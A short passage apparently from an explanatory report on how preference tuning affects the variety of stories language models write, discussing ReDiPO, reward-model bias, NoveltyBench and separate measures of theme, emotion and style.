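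ReDiPO should be less exposed to this problem because it pairs stories with similar rewards. But the instruct model rewrites the base model's stories and may give them the openings it tends to use. No one has directly tested either possibility yet, and the finding doesn't mean that every method would fail in the same way. Correcting the reward model, as D2-Align tries to do for images, might work better than adding a diversity bonus to a biased score.

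The NoveltyBench results show that preference tuning need not reduce the number of different answers to a request for a sport, a shop or a monster, but they don't show that ten stories would be of ten different kinds. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes a related criticism, that counts of repeated words and embedding distances don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. It measures theme, emotion and style separately. Developers could train a model using one measure of variety and test it with measures like these, so that the model hasn't been trained to score well on the test.
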